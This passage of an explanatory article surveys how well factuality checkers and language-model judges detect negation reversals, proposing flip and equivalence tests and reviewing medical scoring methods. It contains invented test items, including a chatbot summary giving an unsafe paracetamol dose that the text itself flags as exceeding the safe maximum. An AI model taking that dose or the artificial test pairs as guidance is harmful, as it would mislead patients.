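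The benchmark's final score merges "contradictory" with "unsupported", but a tester looking for reversals can keep the sentences labelled "contradictory" and send them to a person. A program can confirm that each quotation occurs in the source. Asking for the strongest passage against a sentence is useful even when the judge has found one that supports it, because a page may repeat a myth before rejecting it.

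Quotations also help keep a judge's prior knowledge out of the verdict. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) found that GPT-based checkers' prior knowledge influenced their judgments, and that they did worse when the source contradicted real-world facts. A judge might therefore pass an answer that gives the correct advice even if the source gives the opposite advice.

FACTS Grounding gives judges the full document, up to 32,000 tokens, rather than a few retrieved sentences. This lets the judge connect a permission with an exception several pages later. But the documents average only 2,500 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about very long ones.

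Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own answers about 3% higher than those of other models, so they averaged the scores of three judges from different companies to reduce this bias. Averages suit a leaderboard, but having a person review every sentence that at least one judge marks as contradictory is a safer way to find rare reversals.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes the second version of the benchmark, which keeps the tasks but replaces the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and slightly changes the prompt. This version still gives one verdict per answer and doesn't report contradictions separately.

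### How well judges agree with people

The second version's developers tested their judges on 320 answers with human labels. The numbers of answers below follow from the percentages they published.

| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught | Sound answers wrongly failed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 | 72% |
| A judge that passes everything | 0 of 68 | 0 of 252 | 79% |

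Accuracy is useless here because a judge that caught no ungrounded answers would score highest. If the two judges' errors were independent, flagging every answer that either judge rejected would catch 83% of the ungrounded answers but also wrongly flag 39% of the grounded ones. Having people review only the alleged contradictions would probably result in far fewer false alarms.

Judges seem to do better when they grade single sentences or claims. Zhang and colleagues, who studied how labellers average over a summary, compared five judges with a person on 492 sentences. The best, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the person on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection. Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a judge checked single facts from meeting summaries. Its kappa for faithfulness was 0.62 with one annotator and 0.57 with the other,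 lower than the annotators' agreement with each other. The researchers chose equal numbers of facts that the judge called supported and unsupported. Kappa would probably be lower on an ordinary sample, where the judge called about 79% of facts supported.

A language model judge sometimes does better than ordinary annotators. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared both with an expert's labels on 522 support cases. A GPT-4o judge beat the annotators' majority vote on almost every measure. The judge only had to answer three yes/no questions about each summary, including whether the summary was true to the conversation.

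A prompt that works well on the examples used to write it may work less well on new ones. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers revised a prompt until DeepSeek V4 Pro matched their labels more closely on 540 examples. Its agreement with the labels, measured by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.56 on those examples but 0.35 on 108 new ones. Another model, Kimi, scored 0.71 on both sets with the same prompt, so they chose it as their main judge.

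A judge can also give different verdicts on the same input from one run to the next. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran each judge three times on the SummaC collections. Taking the majority vote raised Llama 3.1's balanced accuracy only a little, from an average of 59.1% in single runs to 61.4%. Both are well below the 72% that Laban and colleagues got from their zero-shot entailment method in 2021.

A judge's agreement with people also depends on which people rate the summaries. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with two sets of human ratings. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers weren't rating at random, and a judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap.

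None of these studies measured agreement on reversals alone. A tester who plans to rely on a judge needs labelled reversals and sound answers that were not used to write the judge's prompt. The tester should report both the agreement figure and who supplied the labels.

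## Testing whether the checker notices negation

A few dozen short texts are enough to test whether a checker detects a missing "not", which published scores don't show. The *flip test* makes the smallest edit that reverses the meaning of a faithful answer, and the checker passes only if its verdict changes. The *equivalence test* rewrites the answer with a different negation that means the same thing, so the verdict must stay the same.

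Reversals are needed to catch a checker that ignores "not", because it will correctly accept every equivalent rewrite. Equivalent rewrites are needed as well, because a checker that flags any new wording will correctly flag every reversal.

### Six medical instructions

The sources and answers in this table are invented.

| Feature | Source | Reversed answer (must fail) | Equivalent answer (must pass) |
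|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" | Do not crush the capsules. | Crush the capsules. | Leave the capsules uncrushed. |
| "Avoid" | Avoid alcohol while taking this medicine. | You need not avoid alcohol while taking this medicine. | Do not drink alcohol while taking this medicine. |
| "Unless" | Do not drive unless your vision is clear. | Do not drive if your vision is clear. | Do not drive if your vision is not clear. |
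| "Un-" | Use the syringe only if the seal is unbroken. | Use the syringe only if the seal is broken. | Use the syringe only if the seal is not broken. |
| Double negative | Take the evening dose. | Do not take the evening dose. | Do not skip the evening dose. |
| "Without" | Take the tablets without food. | Take the tablets with food. | Take the tablets, but not with food. |

Three of the reversed answers contain no negative word and three contain a "not". If the tester made every reversal by adding "not", a checker could pass the flip test by flagging every "not". In the rows for "avoid", "unless" and the double negative, the reversed and equivalent answers both contain "not", so the checker has to identify what the "not" applies to.

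An entailment model may label the reversed "unless" answer neutral instead of contradictory, because someone who never drives would obey both rules. The tester should count either label as a catch, but a filter that uses only contradiction scores would miss the error if the label is neutral.

Equivalent rewrites are harder to write than reversals. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, point out that "not unattractive" does not imply "attractive". Similarly, a drug that is "not unsafe" may fall short of "safe". Words with no middle ground make better test items. For example, a seal that is "not unbroken" is broken. Medical records need their own items, since doctors also write "NAD" for "no abnormality detected", or report a normal chest X-ray without using any negative word.

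Two people should label every pair independently, as they would real answers. If they disagree about a pair, it doesn't belong in the test.

These tests are easy because they change only a word or two in a short sentence. Real reversals often come with other rewording or result from a lost heading. A checker that fails the flip test is unfit to look for reversals, but one that passes may still miss these harder cases. FactCC's training data included edits like the one in the first row, so it could do well there and badly on "avoid".

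### Reporting both results

The tester should also give the checker the faithful answer in its original wording, because flagging a reversal means little if the checker flags the original too. Each source then has three verdicts. In these invented results for 100 sources, all three checkers pass every original.

| Checker | Reversed answers flagged | Equivalent answers passed | Average | All three verdicts right |
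|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores negation | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Flags any new wording | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Notices most negations | 90 | 84 | 87 | 77 |

The average makes the first two checkers look partly effective, although neither can distinguish a reversal from a paraphrase. It is better to report the two results separately, along with the share of sources on which all three verdicts are right.

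If only one number can be reported, the lower of the two results is a good choice. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) use this kind of score in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. They asked 29 models yes/no questions about what follows from sentences with words such as "probably" and "might". Most models leaned towards yes or towards no whatever the question was, so they scored each model by the lower of its accuracy on questions where yes was right and its accuracy on questions where no was right. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero. Only nine of the 29 models did better than chance.

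The wording of the question also affects accuracy. When Hasan and colleagues expressed the same negation with a prefix ("Is it incorrect that...?") or with a separate word ("Is it not correct that...?"), accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points. Part of the gap may arise because people often ask "Is it not correct that...?" when they expect a yes. A tester using a language model as a judge should ask the same positive question every time, such as "Does the source support this answer?", so that negation appears only in the texts being compared.

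### What small models did with an added "not"

In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) built the NegHalu dataset for a large flip test. They started from three existing collections of faithful and hallucinated texts, including answers, dialogue replies, summaries and biographies. GPT-4o added one "not" to each of 6,257 texts so that the correct label changed. Three runs of GPT-4o then checked the results, and the researchers kept only the 1,950 pairs that all three runs accepted. They read all of these pairs and corrected or reworded 29.

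Four open models with four to eight billion parameters judged both versions of each text. The table gives their accuracy on HaluEval, the largest collection, before and after negation. Half of its texts are faithful, so guessing would score 50%. The last two columns count correct verdicts on the negated texts, of which 600 were faithful and 600 hallucinated.

| Model | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries | Faithful texts passed | Hallucinations flagged |
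|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 48.3% → 49.5% | 61.5% → 49.8% | 47.5% → 46.3% | 78 | 504 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.5% → 55.3% | 78.3% → 45.0% | 66.0% → 51.8% | 186 | 422 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.0% → 52.0% | 70.5% → 51.0% | 59.5% → 51.3% | 39 | 578 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.3% → 27.8% | 74.3% → 51.5% | 56.3% → 46.8% | 37 | 467 |

Llama-3-8B started with the highest score and fell to about chance level. Across all three collections, performance dropped in 23 of 24 comparisons. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help reliably. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B scored 50.7% on negated HaluEval texts whether or not it explained its reasoning.

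The models were strongly biased towards calling negated text a hallucination. Mistral-7B caught 96% of the negated hallucinations but accepted only 6.5% of the faithful negated texts. It would score very well on a flip test that made every reversal by adding "not", but an equivalence test would reveal the bias. It is unclear how much stronger the bias was than on the original HaluEval texts, because the paper's counts of correct verdicts on those texts don't match its accuracy figures.

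Some of these "errors" may also be reasonable. GPT-4o turned each hallucination into a faithful text by denying the false claim. In one example, the source names Robert Sheehan and Lily Cole as the stars of a film, and the wrong answer names Michael Sheen. The corrected answer is that the film "did not star Michael Sheen". That is probably true, but the source doesn't mention him, so a strict checker could call the denial unsupported. It also doesn't answer the question of who starred in the film. A tester can avoid this problem by rewriting faithful answers instead, as in the table of medical instructions.

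In a further experiment, Seo and colleagues replaced about a tenth of the explicit negations in HaluEval with words such as "impossible", "useless" and "hardly". Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell by another 10 points on question answering but rose by 6.5 on dialogue. They didn't report results for the new words separately, so the experiment can't show whether "un-" words are harder than "not". Testers should report a separate result for each kind of negation.

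### Equivalent negations in long summaries

Mujahid and colleagues ran an equivalence test on six checkers, using 711 expert-written summaries of court judgments, science fiction stories and computer science papers. GPT-4o edited every summary in seven ways supposed to preserve its meaning, so a good checker's score should barely change. The edits paraphrased, simplified or shortened the text, swapped in synonyms, used a smaller vocabulary, inserted an unrelated sentence from the source, or introduced logically equivalent negations.

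Negation had by far the largest effect of any edit on two of the checkers, MiniCheck and UniEval, which asks a language model questions about a summary. No other edit changed either checker's average score by more than 0.07. The table gives the average scores before and after GPT-4o added the negations.

| Checker | Court judgments | Science fiction | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 → 0.40 | 0.56 → 0.30 | 0.32 → 0.19 |
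| UniEval | 0.82 → 0.39 | 0.68 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.32 |
| SummaC, zero-shot | 0.38 → 0.22 | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.18 → 0.13 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 → 0.23 | 0.23 → 0.22 | 0.23 → 0.22 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 → 0.38 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.21 → 0.20 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 → 0.07 | 0.03 → 0.02 | 0.03 → 0.02 |

The researchers conclude that even the steadiest checkers can't handle equivalent negations, but the negations probably weren't equivalent. When the researchers used an NLI model to compare the edited sentences with the original summaries, it labelled 54% to 68% of the negated sentences contradictory, depending on the collection, but never more than about 5% of the sentences with other edits.

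Mujahid and colleagues argue that we should expect a high rate because GPT-4o could spread a negation over several sentences and preserve the overall meaning. They acknowledge that only people checking the sentences against the source could settle this. The one negated summary they print gives reason to doubt their explanation. It preserves the meaning when it changes "a computationally expensive process" to "not a computationally inexpensive process". But a few lines later, it changes a statement that certain programs learn from observations of fluid dynamics into a statement that they do not. A checker should mark down this reversal.

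How to interpret the results therefore depends on whether the rewrites kept their meaning. If they did, MiniCheck and UniEval failed the test. If many of the rewrites reversed it, those two responded correctly, and AlignScore may have missed real reversals. Its average for the science fiction stories rose slightly, though its scores there were already so low that they had little room to fall. The NLI model's labels can't settle the question, because an NLI model may mistake a double negative that preserves the meaning for a contradiction.

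### Negated questions

Language models had trouble with "not" long before anyone used them as judges. In 2023, Truong and colleagues asked models to complete sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of...". In the GPT-Neo family, larger models were more likely to give a wrong completion like "painkiller". On most tests of entailment with negation, the models did no better than chance, and only those trained to follow instructions did better.

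Newer models still make a related mistake. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models ordinary questions and then negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", which any city other than Madrid would answer correctly. When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. Gemma 3-27B, an open model, changed its answer most often, in 62.6% of cases.

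The repetition rates can't be used to estimate how often these models would miss a reversal when checking an answer against a source. A checker is given both texts and only has to decide whether they agree, while these models had to produce a new answer. The researchers also screened the questions for grammar and clear meaning but allowed unnatural ones, and a model might treat the "not" in "What is not the capital of Spain?" as a mistake.

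The study's quality control comes closest to testing a checker. GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the negation in a question applied to the whole original statement or only part of it. On a sample of 240 questions, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 84.6% of the time. All three annotators agreed on only 77% of the questions, largely because "never" adds a meaning about time that "not" lacks. The model's agreement with the majority suggests that it can often identify the scope of a negation when asked directly.

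None of these studies tested how well a frontier model from 2026 checks flipped and equivalent answers against a source. Anyone who wants to use such a model as a judge will need to run both tests on it.

A negation may shift a checker's scores without changing its verdict, which is a reason to record both. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open models sentences to complete, such as "An animal that cannot fly is a...", and compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong ending. The models preferred the right ending for 92% to 97% of the positive sentences but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Adding the negation shifted the odds towards the right ending in at least 95% of the pairs of positive and negated sentences, but often by too little to change the answer.

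Zhou and colleagues traced much of the models' difficulty with negation to attention in their later layers, where words that often occur together, like "fly" and "bird", reinforce each other. Blocking this attention raised Llama-3.1's accuracy on negated sentences from 50.5% to 67.8%. Yoon and colleagues found that a "not" weakened the original answer inside the model, but often not enough, especially when the model was confident of that answer.

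A checker could have the same weakness. Suppose it scores a faithful answer 0.95 and the reversed answer 0.65, with a threshold of 0.5. It passes both and so fails the flip test, but the negation did lower its score, and a higher threshold might fix the problem. If the scores are 0.95 and 0.94, no sensible threshold will separate them. It is also worth testing the effect of confidence by using some instructions that the model is likely to know well and some for invented medicines.

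### Do models read prohibitions as permissions?

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, including one about a repairman who could rob a store to pay for his daughter's operation. The models had to agree or disagree with a proposal, worded either as "He should rob the store" or as "He should not rob the store". Disagreeing with "should not" counted as endorsing the action.

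By this measure, four small open models endorsed the action 24% of the time when the proposal used "should" and 77% of the time when it used "should not". The rate reached 100% for "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store", but that wording changes more than the negation. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), a companion audit of 23 models by the same researchers, uses the same measure and reports endorsement rates of 80% to 97% for some models under negated wordings.

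The models disagreed with "should not" 77% of the time, so they agreed with it 23% of the time, almost exactly as often as they agreed with "should". They mostly answered "disagree" to both, which is a failure to respond to negation rather than a preference for the forbidden action.

Human coding of 198 responses supports this reading. The measure counted 102 of them as endorsements, but 39 of those were not, and in 25 of those 39 the model's reasoning opposed the action. Elkins and Chun now describe their rates as upper bounds and say they didn't test whether models obey prohibitions. Hasan and colleagues still use the stronger interpretation, citing the 77% as the rate at which open models endorse prohibited actions.

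A second measure in the paper is more useful for testing checkers. If *p*₀ is the rate of agreement with "should" and *p*₁ the rate of agreement with "should not", then

lean = *p*₀ + *p*₁ − 1.

A consistent model has a lean of about 0, because it agrees with one proposal whenever it rejects the other. The small open models had a lean of −0.54, compared with −0.08 for the US commercial models and +0.16 for the Chinese ones. For a checker, *p*₀ and *p*₁ can be the shares of faithful and reversed answers, respectively, that it passes. A positive lean then means that the checker passes too much, and a negative lean means that it flags too much. A checker that decides by coin toss also has a lean of 0, so the lean can only supplement the results of the two tests.

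The models had to give their decision before their reasoning, and in 13% of the coded responses the reasoning contradicted the decision. For the small open models, the figure was 32%. Someone who reads only a judge's explanation could therefore record the wrong verdict. Having the judge reason before it decides may help. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was less than half as sensitive to the wording as the version without reasoning, though it was not fully consistent.

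### Training a checker to notice negation

One early remedy was to train an automatic score on negated sentences. Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, wrote a rule-based program that negates sentences and used it to build the CANNOT dataset. They retrained BLEURT, a learned score that compares a text with a reference, on this dataset to produce NegBLEURT. It did far better than existing scores on negated sentences and about as well as the original BLEURT on other changes.

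NegBLEURT needs a reference text, which most chatbot answers don't have. Like FactCC, it was trained on rule-generated negations, so a good result on similar sentences wouldn't show that it also detects a missing "unless".

Yoon and colleagues show that a model can improve on negated questions without learning negation. They retrained Gemma 3-12B on such questions in several ways. After ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, it changed its answer to 97% of the negated questions in the test set, up from 58%. But it had mostly learned to give one stock alternative for each type of question, such as the same city every time, which made up about 92% of its replies within a category. When the stock alternative was the answer to avoid, the model did worse than before training.

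The paper's own method strengthens the shift that the "not" already causes, especially when the model is confident of its original answer, without telling the model which alternative to give. The retrained model changed 97% of its answers on questions like those in its training and 85% on five other collections, up from 47%, and its replies remained varied.

A checker trained on examples with an added "not" could learn a similar trick, such as flagging every "not" that is missing from the source. The test pairs should therefore include kinds of negation that the training data lacked. If the checker was trained on "not" and "never", the first pairs to look at are those with "avoid", "unless" and "unbroken".

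## Checks built for medical text

A checker is less likely to miss a "not" if it first extracts the polarity of each statement and then compares the polarities. This is practical in medicine because a chest X-ray report, for example, covers a fairly small set of findings, and the main question is whether the patient has each one. Researchers have built such checks for findings and for the effects of treatments. The approach also suits instructions.

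### Deciding whether a finding is present

Hospital databases seldom indexed the findings that doctors had ruled out. *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001) tested NegEx, a set of rules for recognising these findings. *ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extended the rules to cover findings that are historical, hypothetical or about someone else. A polarity checker needs these distinctions too, because "her mother had breast cancer" affirms a cancer that the patient may not have.

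*Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* gives the example "No signs of infection, but pneumonia persists". ConText handles it in four steps.

1. Start with the medical terms in the sentence, here "infection" and "pneumonia".
2. Look for trigger phrases. "No signs of" negates what follows it, and "was ruled out" negates what comes before it. Ignore phrases such as "not only", which contain a trigger but don't deny anything.
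3. Extend the trigger's scope to the end of the sentence (or back to the beginning, for "was ruled out"), but stop at a word such as "but".
4. Mark the terms inside the scope as absent. Assume that any other finding is present, recent and the patient's own.

The rules therefore mark infection as absent and pneumonia as present. Without the rule about "but", they would mark both as absent. The rules work on one sentence at a time, so a line reading "The patient does not have:" has no effect on a list below it.

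ConText is still widely used, and according to *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit*, there is no clear evidence that statistical methods do better. But *PromptRad* (2026) reports that NegBio, another rule-based program, had trouble with phrases as short and simple as "No liver cirrhosis".

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) uses rules to check chest X-ray reports for 14 observations, such as pneumonia or a fracture. It labels each one present, absent or uncertain, or leaves it blank if the report doesn't mention it. "Cannot exclude pneumothorax" contains the trigger "exclude", which would otherwise make the finding absent, so a rule for "cannot exclude" runs first and marks it uncertain. Radiologists also supplied a long list of phrases, so the program labels heart enlargement absent when a report calls the heart's outline "unremarkable".

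Irvin and colleagues tested the program on 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labelled. For the label "absent", its F1 averaged 0.90 across the observations. It was 0.98 for pneumothorax but only 0.75 for pneumonia.

The program gives each observation one label per report, and that label is "present" if any mention is positive, even when all the others are negative. If a report mentions a pneumothorax on the right and none on the left, the label is "present". A summary that swaps the two sides gets the same label, although it reverses both statements.

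Language models don't always label absent findings better than these rules. *CLEAR* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 100 chest X-ray reports, using 13 of the CheXpert observations. The first two columns of results give every observation equal weight, and the last column pools all the labels, so common observations count for more.

| Labeller | F1 for "present" | F1 for "absent" | F1 for "absent", pooled |
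|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert rules | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with five examples | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

GPT-4o was the best of the three at finding what was present and the worst at finding what was absent, so testers should score the two labels separately, even with a newer model.

### Comparing a report with its summary

Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, turned the CheXpert labels into a score. They ran the labeller on a generated summary and on a radiologist's summary of the same report. If *v*ᵢ is the label of finding *i* in the radiologist's summary, *v̂*ᵢ is its label in the generated one, and there are *m* findings, then

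score = (number of findings with *v*ᵢ = *v̂*ᵢ) / *m*.

One example is a report that says "a right apical pneumothorax can be seen". A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The report also describes fluid around both lungs (pleural effusions) and a heart lead that may have moved. The radiologist's summary keeps the pneumothorax and the effusions. One generated summary gets the effusions right but says "no pneumothorax is observed". It scores 0.77 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, while a correct but wordier summary scores 0.44.

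The table compares the faulty summary with the full report, using CheXpert's labels.

| Finding | Report | Faulty summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Present | Absent | Reversal |
| Pleural effusion | Present | Present | Same |
| Fluid inside the lungs (edema) | Absent | Blank | Left out |
| Support device (the heart lead) | Present | Blank | Left out |

Zhang and colleagues' score is less informative because it records only whether a finding is present and counts "uncertain" as present. They used nine findings for reports from this hospital. The faulty summary is wrong about one, so it scores 8/9, or 0.89. A summary that left out the pneumothorax would also score 0.89. To count reversals, a tester should keep all four labels and pick out the findings that change between present and absent.

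The score also depends on the radiologist's summary, which serves as the reference because the labeller was less accurate on the longer findings section of the report. Suppose the report describes mild edema, the radiologist's summary leaves it out, and the generated summary contains "no edema". Neither summary lists edema as present, so the reversal does not lower the score.

Comparing labels works only if the labels for both texts are correct. If one text has "no pneumothorax" and the other has "pneumothorax", a labeller that misses the "no" would mark the finding as present in both, and the summary would pass. The flip and equivalence tests for checkers are just as useful for labellers.

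Zhang and colleagues also trained a summariser to get a high score, which raised its F1 for the nine findings from 56% to 66%. Rewarding it for ROUGE-L alone raised F1 to 63%, so rewarding word overlap can improve a summariser on average, even though word overlap ranks the pneumothorax summaries in the wrong order.

### GREEN and later radiology scores

A fixed list of findings can't cover everything in a report. CheXpert can record that the patient has a support device, for example, but not that the heart lead may be in the wrong place. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, instead trained a language model to compare two reports and count six kinds of error. These are an invented finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, an invented comparison with an earlier scan, and a missing one. The score uses only the errors that could affect the patient's care:

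GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors).

If no findings match, the score is 0. None of the six kinds of error is specific to reversals, so a denied pneumothorax would probably count as a missing finding. Compared with the radiologist's summary, the faulty summary has one match (the effusions) and one error, so it scores 0.5. It would get the same score if it left out the pneumothorax instead of denying it.

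Ostmeier and colleagues compared several scores with the number of errors that six radiologists found in 200 generated reports. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The GREEN score reached 0.63 and ROUGE-L 0.56, while AlignScore and QAFactEval, two of the general-purpose checkers from earlier sections, reached only 0.32. GREEN's error count reached 0.79, close to the radiologists' agreement with each other, which was 0.81. These figures cover errors of every kind, not just polarity errors.

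Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested reversals directly in *RadSEM*. Their method has GPT-5 split both reports into single findings and match those that mean the same thing. GPT-5 isn't allowed to match two findings that can't both be true, so "effusion" never gets credit for resembling "no effusion". The final score gives abnormal findings 90% of the weight and normal ones 10%.

To pass the first test, each score had to be higher for a synonymous rewrite of a finding than for a rewrite with the opposite meaning. To pass the second, it had to be higher for a reworded report than for a version that also changed one abnormal finding to normal. Ties counted as failures.

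| Score | Single findings (599 cases) | Full reports (2,448 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| RadSEM | 99.7% | 95% |
| GREEN | 98.0% | 54% |
| RaTEScore (similarity of medical terms) | 62.4% | 70% |
| ROUGE-1 | 44.7% | – |

GREEN nearly always detected a reversal in a single finding but did little better than chance in a full report. One explanation is that the other findings dilute the effect of the reversal, just as the other sentences in a long answer dilute the effect of a reversed sentence on its SummaC score. The full-report test favours RadSEM because Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 to turn edited lists of findings into reports, and RadSEM uses GPT-5 to turn the reports back into lists.

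Even RadSEM's total score can be high when a generated report reverses findings. In one of the paper's examples, the generated report negates two findings from the original, a curved spine and a prominent aorta. It still scores 0.81 because it matches the other four abnormal findings and all 15 normal ones. The list of unmatched findings is more useful to a tester because it shows the original's "Spine has mild scoliosis" next to the generated report's "Spine shows no scoliotic curvature".

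Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, weight findings by urgency. An urgent finding counts 1, one that changes treatment without being urgent 0.5, a minor one 0.25, and a harmless one 0. The weights can depend on the patient, so calcium in the aorta counts as harmless at 75 but not at 25. If the summary has no errors of detail and the result isn't negative, then

CRIMSON = (weight of correct findings − weight of invented findings) / weight of all findings in the reference.

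If the pneumothorax is urgent and the effusions together count 0.5, the faulty summary scores 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. Missing the effusions instead would give 0.67. These scores reflect harm better than GREEN's, but CRIMSON ignores normal findings, including "no pneumothorax", so it can't distinguish a denial from an omission either. That may be reasonable for grading X-ray reports, where a doctor may assume there is no pneumothorax if the report doesn't mention one, but it means the score can't be used to count reversals.

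In a 30-case test designed by CRIMSON's developers, CRIMSON ranked the reports as three radiologists did in all 30 cases, and GREEN did so in ten. The two scores did about equally well on the older set of radiologists' error counts.

Radiology scores can also penalise sound paraphrases. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) finds that language model judges tend to catch clinically significant errors but have difficulty recognising harmless rewording. General-purpose scores penalise paraphrases too. In *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a study of spine MRI reports, reversing a negation lowered standard scores by 6.6%, while paraphrasing lowered BERTScore by 6.6% and BLEU, a measure of word overlap, by 14.2%.

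Researchers still used GREEN in November 2026. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) reports GREEN scores alongside results from a labeller that covers 55 findings instead of CheXpert's 14. A longer list leaves fewer findings unchecked, but each new label needs its own test on negated text.

### Which way a treatment works

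For medical research, a check should extract the direction of an effect. Evidence Inference, a dataset that Lehman and colleagues published in 2019, has labels for whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it, or made no significant difference. The check has to compare the outcome as well as the direction, because an increase in survival is a benefit but an increase in pain is a harm. For example, "reduced pain" and "increased pain relief" have opposite directions but the same polarity.

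Delta-EI scores summaries of several studies. For each treatment and outcome, a model estimates the probability of each direction of effect, once from the generated summary and once from a human-written one. Delta-EI adds up the distances between the two sets of probabilities, so a lower score is better.

Delta-EI measures distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the three directions as unordered. Suppose the human-written summary has a 90% probability of "increase" and 5% for each of the others. The distance is 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1 whether the generated summary has 90% on "decrease" or 90% on "no difference". Delta-EI therefore gives the same penalty to a summary that reverses an effect and one that reports no effect.

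Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, tested Delta-EI and six other scores. Their summaries came from a 2022 competition with two datasets, one of 4,600 Cochrane reviews and the other, MS², of about 20,000 reviews from the PubMed database. Two annotators with biomedical training answered eight questions about 100 Cochrane summaries from each of six systems. Two of the questions were about the direction of the effect, in the generated summary and in the review's own conclusions.

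People can label direction reliably. The two annotators agreed on 90% of the directions for the summaries they both read, with a kappa of 0.85 for the original conclusions and 0.78 for the generated summaries, but their kappa was 0.24 on whether the two texts were about the same outcome.

The seven automatic scores were almost unrelated to whether a summary had the right direction. Delta-EI had the strongest correlation, at −0.06. The sign is right, since a lower Delta-EI is better, but the correlation is too weak to be useful. The score named "NLI" measures only the similarity of two embeddings from a model trained on NLI data, so the study doesn't show how well an entailment model would detect a reversed effect.

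The rankings of the six systems disagree as well (1 is best).

| System | ROUGE | Delta-EI | Direction, by human labels | Overall human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITTC-1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| ITTC-2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| BART-large | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| LED-base-16k | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| SciSpace | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| BART (baseline) | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

ITTC-2 ranked first on ROUGE and Delta-EI but last on direction. Six systems are too few for a precise comparison, but anyone choosing by the automatic scores would have picked the system that most often got the direction wrong. Overall human preference wasn't a much safer guide, since five raters who chose which of two summaries better reflected the original conclusions ranked ITTC-2 second. Testers who want to know about direction therefore need to ask about it specifically.

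The systems also relied on stock phrases. Some seven-word sequences appeared in up to 70% of generated summaries, and Wang and colleagues warn that such phrases can express the direction, as in "there is insufficient evidence to support the use". A system that always wrote this would be right whenever the evidence was insufficient, so testers should report accuracy separately for each direction.

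These systems are several generations old. In *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (2025), GPT-4's factuality ratings correlated at 0.55 with people's, while several other automatic scores correlated only weakly. But that figure is for factuality in general, so it doesn't establish that GPT-4 can judge direction.

### Comparing instructions row by row

Instructions need a table with at least four fields: the action, whether the text is for or against it, any condition, and the dose. Suppose a hospital tells a patient:

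"Keep taking one blood pressure tablet each morning. Stop the water tablets until your blood test on Friday. Do not take ibuprofen with these tablets. For pain, take two paracetamol up to four times a day."

A chatbot summarises this as:

"Take one blood pressure tablet each morning and continue the water tablets. Avoid ibuprofen with these tablets. For pain, take two paracetamol up to six times a day."

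The paracetamol dose in this quotation is unsafe. Two 500 mg tablets six times a day is 6 g, which exceeds the usual adult maximum of 4 g in 24 hours.

In the table, each arrow leads from the hospital's instruction to the chatbot's.

| Action | Polarity | Condition | Dose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take blood pressure tablets | For → for | None | One each morning → same | Sound |
| Take water tablets | Against → for | Until Friday's blood test → none | None | Reversal |
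| Take ibuprofen | Against → against | With these tablets → same | None | Sound |
| Take paracetamol | For → for | For pain → same | Two, up to four times a day → two, up to six times a day | Wrong number |

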